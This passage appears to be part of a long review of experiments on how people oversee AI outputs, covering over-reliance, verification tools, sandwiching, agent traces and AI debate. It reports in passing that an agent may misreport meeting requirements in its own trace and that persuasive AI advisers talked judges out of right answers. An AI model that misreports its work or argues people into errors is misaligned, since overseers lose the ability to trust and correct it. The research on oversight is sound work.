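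Much of this reduction in searching was sensible, because the AI's figures were calibrated and a search was unlikely to improve the answer when the figure was near 0% or 100%. Overruling the AI reduced participants' accuracy more than searching less did. When the AI's figure was 81%, for example, participants were right about 78% of the time, compared with 81% for the AI. They did worse than the AI whenever its figure was below 33% or above 69%, but better when it was around 50%, where they were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%.

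Agarwal and colleagues then compared several ways of dividing the work in a second experiment:

| Who decides | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's figures | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's figures | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise, without its figures | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise, with its figures | 74.9% |

Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its figures for the remaining cases made almost no difference. People contributed more by researching statements the AI was unsure about than by reviewing its confident verdicts, which added very little.

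Agarwal and colleagues attribute the overruling to participants' overconfidence in their own research. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true. In the researchers' statistical model, participants gave about the right weight to the AI's figures but too much to their own findings. The model also implies that the drop in effort only modestly worsened the information participants gathered.

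This 2024 experiment used GPT-4o without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of work between humans and the AI would be negligibly more accurate than leaving every verdict to the AI. That estimate applies to short factual statements, which are much easier to check than a proof or a research plan.

A better AI could lead to worse decisions if it made people put in too little effort. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, proposed this in a formal model and tested it with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. They decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could check their decisions against applicants' scores on an international skills test. Some recruiters had no AI, some had one that was right about 75% of the time, and others had one that was right about 85%. Agarwal and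 colleagues cite a nearly 40% fall in effort with the more accurate advice.

The study is well known partly through Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, where he reports that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with the weaker AI or none. But Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, so those with the better AI did slightly better than those without any.

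Recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed it on every résumé. Departing from its advice lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points, a loss that is hard to attribute to too much trust. Collins concludes that the recruiters, if anything, relied on the AI too little, and that simple predictions like these should be left to the AI.

The case for the weaker AI rests on a different measure, which accounts for recruiters' confidence in each decision. Its group did better on that measure, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The recruiters had also read different descriptions of the two systems. One description said the system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other said it had performed "well" and made "some". Collins points out that this wording, rather than the systems' accuracy, may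 have changed how people worked. He expects the fall in time and effort to hold up better than the difference in recruiters' accuracy.

Both experiments asked people to decide one case at a time, with at most one AI adviser, so neither shows how people divide their effort among several candidates. A fact-checker who skips a search because the AI expresses certainty loses little, but an overseer who reads only the patch with the highest stated confidence out of five may never read the best one.

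### Advice from several AIs at once

An overseer who asks several models the same question also learns whether they agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied how people use that information. Participants in Japan made 50 yes-or-no predictions from short profiles, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether one person would want to see another again after a speed date. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. The study measured predictions made after advice rather than choices among finished outputs.

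Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. Three advisers helped more than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no clear difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

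Two more advisers would add a lot if their errors were independent. The majority among three such advisers, each right 70% of the time, is right 78% of the time, and the majority among five is right 84% of the time. But the AIs in this experiment were simple statistical models trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors. (GPT-4o only put their reasons into words.)

Unanimous advice had a strong pull. The table covers people who had three advisers and whose first answer differed from the majority's. It shows how often they switched to the majority's answer:

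| Task | Advisers agreeing | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Three of three | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Two of three | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Three of three | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Two of three | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Three of three | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Two of three | 37% | 35% |

People switched answers far more often when the advisers agreed, but they switched almost as readily to a wrong answer as to a right one. On two of the tasks, unanimous advice changed their answers slightly more often when it was wrong. The averages are rough because each person saw few cases where every adviser was wrong. Still, they suggest that participants were responding to the number of votes and got little from the advisers' written reasons.

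Counting votes was a reasonable strategy here, because unanimous advisers were usually right. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people's final answers were generally more accurate than their first ones, both when all three advisers agreed and when one of them dissented. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy, and participants became less confident. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone did not change accuracy.

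The same strategy is riskier when the votes all come from one model, because its answers tend to share mistakes. Participants in this experiment kept a correct first answer only 21% to 42% of the time when three advisers all disagreed with it, so someone who spots a shared mistake may well accept it anyway.

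## Experiments that change the cost of checking

The judges in Wen's reading task all had three minutes, so the results cannot show how much better they would have done if checking had been quicker. To find out whether the difficulty of checking causes bad choices, researchers have to change it for some people and not for others.

If people accept wrong AI answers out of habit, they won't use an easier check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely think through each AI recommendation and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. Earlier experiments seemed to support this, because people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation accepted wrong answers at least as often as people who saw only the answer.

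In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain those results differently. They argue that the explanations saved people no effort because reading them took about as much effort as doing the tasks. For example, someone checking an AI's argument about a passage still has to read the passage. If people weigh effort against reward, an explanation should help only when it makes mistakes much easier to find.

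### Mazes with the route marked

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilots. Small mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and large ones 50.

Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route to it, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of steps ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully could find the mistake.

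The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted. Their estimates appear to be in log-odds, so the last column of the table shows the effect of each one on someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers.

| Change | Maze | Estimated fall in over-reliance (95% interval) | 50% acceptance would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze instead of a medium one, no route shown | Small | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 2% |
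| Highlighted route instead of none | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46% |
| Highlighted route instead of none | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29% |
| Highlighted route instead of none | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% |
| Highlighted route instead of a written one | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 16% |
| Highlighted route instead of a written one | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16% |
| 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28% |

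The written and highlighted routes contained the same steps, but the highlighted one was much easier to follow. People accepted fewer wrong answers with the highlighted route, while the written route was no better than no route. This fits the idea that people skip a check when it takes too much effort. But some people may have tried to follow the written steps and got lost, which would also lead them to accept wrong answers.

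The reward comparison avoids that problem, because the mazes were equally hard at both rates of pay. People accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more, so at least some over-reliance was a choice. The effect looks modest for a fifty-fold raise. Participants may have had other reasons to try hard even for a cent, and a few said they enjoyed the puzzles.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce over-reliance when a task is hard. The highlighted route helped in large mazes in both the first study and the study that varied pay. However, the evidence that it helped less in smaller mazes is weak, because the intervals overlap. Also, people probably accepted so few wrong answers in small mazes that a highlighted route could hardly reduce the number further.

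In another version, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. But a developer who could mark an AI's mistakes this reliably could correct them instead. Even the ordinary highlighted route was more useful than most AI explanations, because a route that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right.

The last study measured how much people would give up for an easier check. Participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving one with the route shown. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one, and about 17 more for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one. The direction of these differences is more reliable than their size, because under the published formula, someone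 who chose the route twice in a row would see the credits offered for it fall from 50 to 25, then rise to 37.5.

Many of the errors in these studies may have been reasonable. A perfect check would have raised the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 100%, which was worth 0.2 cents when a correct answer paid 1 cent and 10 cents when it paid 50 cents. Most of the studies paid a base rate of 20 cents a minute. Someone who valued their time at that rate should have checked a 50-cent maze only if checking took less than 30 seconds, and a 1-cent maze almost never.

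*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Showing only part of an explanation reduced over-reliance. Partial explanations are meant to make people think harder, whereas the highlighted routes in the maze studies saved them effort, so the result does not replicate those studies.

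### Values on the screen

To check a patch by running it, a programmer has to decide which values to print, add the print statements and match the output to the code, then repeat this for each patch. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested an editor that automates this work. When a user previews an AI suggestion, the editor shows the values each line produces and updates them after every edit.

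Fifteen of the seventeen participants were students. Eight participants had the live values, and the other nine had a button that ran the code and showed its output. Everyone had ten minutes for each of two tasks and saw the same five AI suggestions per task. One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the suggestions did this correctly. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct.

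Ferdowsi and colleagues counted six failures to validate the suggestions, all in the group without live values:

| Task | Failure | With live values | Without live values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs | Submitted a wrong program without noticing | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 |
| Dog data | Ran out of time before finishing their checks | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 |

Only the three people in the first row misjudged their solution. Ferdowsi and colleagues call the failures in the second row under-reliance, though running out of time is different from distrusting a good suggestion. They also count a check as successful if someone correctly identified the bugs but ran out of time to fix them, so a successful check did not always produce a working program.

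One of the three who submitted a wrong program never ran the code, and the other two tested only one suggestion. One of them had relied on an incorrect comment in the code that ties were resolved alphabetically. In the group with live values, five of the eight found the problem by noticing that several letter pairs had the same count.

The sample is too small to establish that live values prevented failures. For each task, the difference between the groups gives a p-value of 0.206, so a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. With no failures in the live group, five of the nine people in the other group would have had to fail the same task to bring the p-value below 0.05. If the true failure rate with live values were 30%, a group of eight would still have no failures about 6% of the time.

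One person failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people. Comparing five people out of nine with none out of eight gives a p-value of about 0.03. But this comparison combines two different kinds of failure, and anyone making it now would be choosing it after seeing the results.

There is somewhat better evidence that live values changed how people checked. On the dog task, people with live values typically spent 14% of their time reading the list of suggestions, while the other group spent 30%. They also found the task less mentally demanding and less frustrating. The letter-pair task showed no clear difference in either respect.

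### Asking only where the candidates disagree

An overseer can also save effort by checking only the cases where the candidates disagree. A case that every candidate handles the same way may reveal a shared mistake, but it can't help her choose between them. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues built PICK, a tool that finds the cases where candidates disagree and asks the user about them.

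One use is choosing among regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings of characters and not others. Suppose a user wants words made only of the letters a and b, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position. An AI proposes two patterns:

`((a|b)b)+(a|b)?`

`((a|b)b)+`

Here `(a|b)` means either letter, `+` means one or more repetitions, and `?` marks an optional part. Both patterns match words built from pairs that end in b, but only the first allows one extra letter at the end.

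1. PICK works out which words one pattern matches and the other doesn't. These are the words of three, five or more letters, always an odd number, that have a b in every even position.
2. It shows the user two of them, such as "aba" and "bbb", and asks whether each fits the description.
3. The user says yes to "aba". This counts as a vote for the first pattern and a vote against the second.
4. The user says yes to "bbb". The second pattern now has two votes against it, so PICK drops it and keeps the first.

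The user never has to read the patterns. This is useful because the second pattern looks plausible. When participants chose from a list of four patterns without PICK, 19 out of 50 chose the second.

If the user rejects a word, PICK counts a vote against every pattern that matches it, but no vote for the others. A pattern therefore cannot win just because the user has rejected everything else. Some patterns differ on only one string, so a single vote against one of them is enough to remove it.

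PICK normally removes a pattern only after two votes against it, because people make mistakes. If a user answers four questions with a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, the correct pattern survives 95% of the time, compared with 66% if a single vote were enough to remove it.

In two online studies, Prasad and colleagues compared people who used PICK with people who chose from a list unaided, with 50 people in each group. The first four tasks in the table used regular expressions, and the last three used access-control policies, which specify who may use which files or systems and how.

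| Task | Chose from a list | Used PICK, candidates visible | Used PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

PICK users did better than the unaided group on every task, and at least one PICK group was significantly more accurate on five of the seven. Experience with regular expressions was not enough to prevent errors. None of the 13 unaided participants who used them regularly got both the first task and the dates task right.

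The researchers did not report how long participants took, because they could not tell whether participants were multitasking. The studies show that PICK users chose more accurately, but not whether they spent less effort.

A third study suggests that the number of questions stays manageable as candidates are added. It used linear temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of events. People who found the correct formula had to answer a median of 8 questions with three candidates, 16 with seven and 14 with nine. The participants were novices and were right 56% of the time, while people trained in the notation had scored 43% and 44% in earlier studies. But the trained people had to write the formulas themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of PICK.

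PICK needs a language in which a program can calculate exactly where two candidates differ, and no program can do this for ordinary code in general. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that uses tests instead. A language model writes several programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every program on every test. The user then answers a question about the test that comes closest to splitting the programs in half, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer. If every test split them exactly in half, four questions would reduce sixteen programs to one.

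For example, a user might want a function that recognises two lowercase strings joined by an underscore. TiCoder could ask whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that accepts this input.

Fifteen programmers tried three versions of the tool, one on each of three tasks. Each task had five suggested programs, one of them correct. Mean correctness was 0.40 when people saw all five programs without answering questions. It was 0.84 when they first said whether each of two tests should pass, and 0.64 when they had to supply the correct output for the tests. Only the improvement to 0.84 was statistically significant. Average time per task fell from 328 seconds without questions to 284 and 254 seconds with them, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

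Supplying an answer was harder than judging one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 correctly said that the test should pass. When people had to supply the answer themselves, half of them wrongly wrote 3. TiCoder acts on a single answer, so this mistake would make it discard every correct program.

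### When every candidate is wrong

None of the four patterns in the dates task was correct, so the right response was to reject them all. Only 26% of the 50 people choosing from a list did so, while 19 picked the third pattern, which wrongly allows 31 April and rejects 31 January. About two-thirds of PICK users correctly ended with no pattern left.

This result probably overstates how well PICK users judged dates, because someone who answered carelessly would also tend to reject every pattern, which counted as correct on this task. On the access-control tasks, PICK users were two to four times as likely as the unaided group to reject every candidate even though one was correct. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison and did not test whether the difference was significant. Rejecting everything is often the safer mistake, since the user learns that something has gone wrong and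 can revise the request. PICK then applies their earlier answers to the new candidates.

Asking about disagreements is less useful when the candidates share a mistake. If every remaining pattern accepts 31 February, a question about that date cannot separate them, so PICK would not select it for that purpose. An overseer might therefore answer every question correctly and still finish with a bad candidate. PICK may still expose the error by chance, because it can keep presenting questions about the last remaining pattern until that pattern has enough votes in its favour. The risk of a shared mistake is greater when all the candidates come from one model.

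TiCoder cannot create a correct program by discarding bad ones. In simulations where a program stood in for a user who never made a mistake, the share of tasks on which TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct had risen by an average of 38 percentage points after five questions.

### Requiring a reason

Developers can also try to prevent careless acceptance by making decisions take more effort. Buçinca and colleagues tried this with design features that push people to think before following an AI. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these features made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

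Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had better results with students in a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal, and the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to suggest four sound revisions and four flawed ones. The flaws were a made-up or misused theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of the results and an unsuitable structure.

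The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 others to do the same but write a short reason each time. Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They also accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. Treating each group's averages as one person's gives a sensitivity (*d'*) of about 1.3 with reasons and 0.5 without. The students who gave reasons were therefore better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more suspicious.

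Students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so the requirement didn't favor rejection. It may have worked because writing a reason takes some thought about the suggestion, which leaves less extra work for anyone who wants to check it properly. Asking for a reason might also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues could not separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending more time and effort.

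Making students decide on each suggestion separately did not seem to help. Of those who had to accept or reject suggestions one by one without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight, compared with 32% of a third group that had a single option to accept everything. Among students who gave reasons, 16% accepted all eight.

Among students who did not accept everything, those who gave reasons typically spent 297 seconds on their decisions, compared with 121 for those who gave none. The difference was about 22 seconds per suggestion. With half the suggestions flawed, students spent roughly three extra minutes for each bad suggestion they avoided accepting. If only one in ten were flawed and students judged them equally well, they would spend about 15 extra minutes for each one avoided. Requiring a reason for every small edit could then waste more time than it saves, though it might be worthwhile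 for a decision with serious consequences.

Many of the written reasons had little substance. Students often accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "stronger evidence" or "worth adding". Of those who rejected the suggestion with the made-up theory, only 14 said it was factually wrong or doubtful. Another 18 rejected it solely because it didn't fit their argument, so they might have accepted another made-up theory that supported it. Some of the students who spotted the problem already knew enough about theories of learning to recognise it. Tao and colleagues worry that asking for reasons may mostly help students with this knowledge, but they could not test this because the activity was anonymous.

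## Experiments that give overseers an AI assistant

PICK and TiCoder work only on outputs that a program can run or analyse, but a language model can help assess almost any output, including legal answers and research plans. It can look up sources, point out a suspected mistake or argue against an output. The overseer spends less time on each verdict but also has to judge the assistant.

How hard it is to check an AI assistant's report depends on whether the report identifies a problem. Suppose a programmer asks an AI reviewer about a patch that takes twenty minutes to read. If the reviewer points to a line that charges customers twice, she can read that line and confirm the bug in two minutes. If it reports no problems, she has no specific line to check, so she must either trust it or spend twenty minutes reading the patch. The reviewer therefore makes it much faster to confirm that a patch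 is bad than to confirm that it is good.

### Sandwiching

Many of these experiments follow a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. Participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers later grade those answers against the experts' answers.

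*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment of this kind. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants didn't have time to read within the five-minute limit.

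| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People assisted by the model scored about ten points or more above both unassisted people and the model alone. However, only five people worked on each task, and Bowman and colleagues dropped the best performer from each group because that person outscored the model without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers don't. Despite this feedback, they were often overconfident. When the group's combined answer to an exam question carried the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

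*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a later study led by the firm Modulo Research, looked at how participants had achieved these scores. People who got an exam question right had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who got one wrong (5.6), and accuracy was highest when participants sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

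That strategy can produce a large gain even if participants never catch the model's mistakes on unfamiliar questions. Suppose a participant knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, so she scores 55% alone. If the model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, copying it whenever she doesn't know the answer raises her score to 76%. These figures are close to the real ones for the exam questions. But harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations, so the message counts don't prove that people copied. The story questions showed no such pattern, and participants often asked the model for quotations they could look up in the story.

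### Evidence or a verdict

An overseer may be tempted to copy an AI assistant's verdict, but she has to judge for herself if the assistant only finds quotations. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared these kinds of help on a fact-checking task in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's Gemini models had given to users, and used careful raters' verdicts as gold labels. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

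The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual people recruited online were right on 75.1%, and majority votes among them on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5% and the majority votes on 71.3%. Using the majority votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

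They then tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences, each with a separate group. The table shows how often people in some of these groups were right when the AI's own verdict was right and when it was wrong. Some groups never saw that verdict.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
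| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Worse than without help |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Worse than without help |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained the most when it was right, but they over-relied on it when it was wrong. Overall, only search results with quotations clearly helped, raising accuracy to 73.3%. Jain and colleagues report 69.3% accuracy without help, although the numbers in the table imply about 67%. The evidence for the improvement is moderate, because its p-value is 0.023 and chance alone would produce one that low among nine comparisons roughly a fifth of the time.

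Combining the AI's confident verdicts with votes from people who had the quotations gave the study's best result, 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the rise from 89.3%, because the votes with quotations came later and some of the same people could take part again. By a third round, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. In that round, quotations no longer helped people on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's full output made them less accurate. The estimated effect would lower a person's accuracy from 75% to about 69%.

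Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found a similar difference between evidence and explanations (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). They asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, because they had prompted a model to write plausible errors. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI's explanation.

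The last two columns below are estimates from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Help | Seconds per correct verdict | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people given explanations clearly missed more of the errors. The explanations mostly made people more willing to judge an answer correct, and did not make them much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity (*d'*), calculated by treating each group's averages as one person's, was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups.

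This can look harmless or even helpful when errors are rare. If only 5 answers in 100 were wrong and these rates stayed the same, people with explanations would make about 5 mistakes and people with the full article would make about 10. But someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would also make 5.

The explanations were also biased. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. An assistant instructed to look for faults might have done less damage.

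### Knowing when to ask a person

Jain's method of sending uncertain cases to people works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested the method on a wider range of problems, including graduate-level science, long documents, factual questions and spotting deception. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 people recruited online.

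On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and majority votes among people were right 49.9% of the time. The best way of dividing the questions between them scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was far too small to tell a gain of that size from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing of questions between people and the AI could have raised accuracy to nearly 78%. But the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception tasks, given one right answer and one wrong answer, choosing the more confident one would have been no better than tossing a coin.

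Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 tested. People improved by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller improvement could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this difference over-reliance. It shows that people rarely corrected the AI, but not that the AI misled them overall, because they did no worse with help than without it on the questions the AI got wrong. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

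The other method broke each question into about nine smaller ones and asked people only those the AI was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages, but people were asked only 0.5% of the smaller questions for these, so the AI probably produced most of the gain. Accuracy fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. These percentages come from small groups of questions, since the 122 questions were spread over eight sources.

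The method scored zero on deception. In one case, the AI split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening advice, and none of them covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People without assistance had done fairly well on some of these tasks. They were right 83.3% of the time on one set, compared with 81.7% for the AI, partly because people noticed manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats. An assistant that decides what the overseer looks at can therefore remove a question the overseer would have answered well.

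### Reviewing an agent's steps

Overseers increasingly have to judge work by agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. The agent usually provides a trace, a record of what it did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser.

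In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

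The second study tested three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The full trace was always available.

| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
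| Text with linked screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. This mistake is easy to make with a flowchart, because the plan can look sensible even if the agent carried out a step carelessly, such as by reading the wrong price. The checklist worked best, though it took the longest. But each type of summary came with different tasks, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the tasks were.

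For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace, with links from each requirement to the relevant step. Each participant judged four results with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the results were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% without it. People who correctly rejected a result took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, down from 271 with the ordinary trace.

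The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface because they wrongly rejected no good results, compared with two with the ordinary trace. When they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

The checklist may have encouraged this confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand to imitate an automatically generated one, and they based it on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. A summary like this can help people navigate the work, but it can't reveal errors in the agent's account.

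### Two assistants on opposite sides

An overseer can use an AI assistant that looks for faults in the outputs. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques other models' code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models became better at criticism, but their own outputs also became harder to criticise.

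Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, takes the idea further. Two copies of a model defend different answers, and a judge picks the one with the stronger case. An overseer choosing between two patches could have one copy defend each. The hope is that a lying debater will lose, because an equally capable opponent can point to the weak step in the liar's argument, and the judge then has to check only that step.

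Early results on debate were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages, but debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half had mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. They gave a first answer, questioned either two AI debaters or one AI adviser over three rounds, and answered again. The adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

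The results for the single adviser show how much damage a persuasive wrong assistant can do:

| Judge's first answer | Adviser argued for | Sessions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

When the adviser argued against a judge who was right, it talked the judge out of the right answer about half the time. Adding an opposing adviser made this less likely, at least for judges with mainstream views. Those judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Sceptical judges showed no clear difference between the two formats.

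However, debate sessions took about 11 minutes each, and debate produced roughly one extra correct verdict for every 14 or 15 claims. Each extra correct verdict therefore took more than two and a half hours of a person's time, which might be reasonable for a medical guideline but not for routine rating.

Carro and colleagues ran a newer test with much stronger debaters, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Their five experiments involved 507 people and covered ten little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left accuracy about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

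This is weaker support for debate than it looks. The debate group started below 50% on a choice between two statements, so random guessing would also have improved its score. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges ending up right. Guessing would give 46 on average, so the result could easily be luck. A weighted combination of several judges' answers after a debate scored higher, at 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim instead of the one debated. These judges' accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could also be due to chance.

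### An adviser that is usually right

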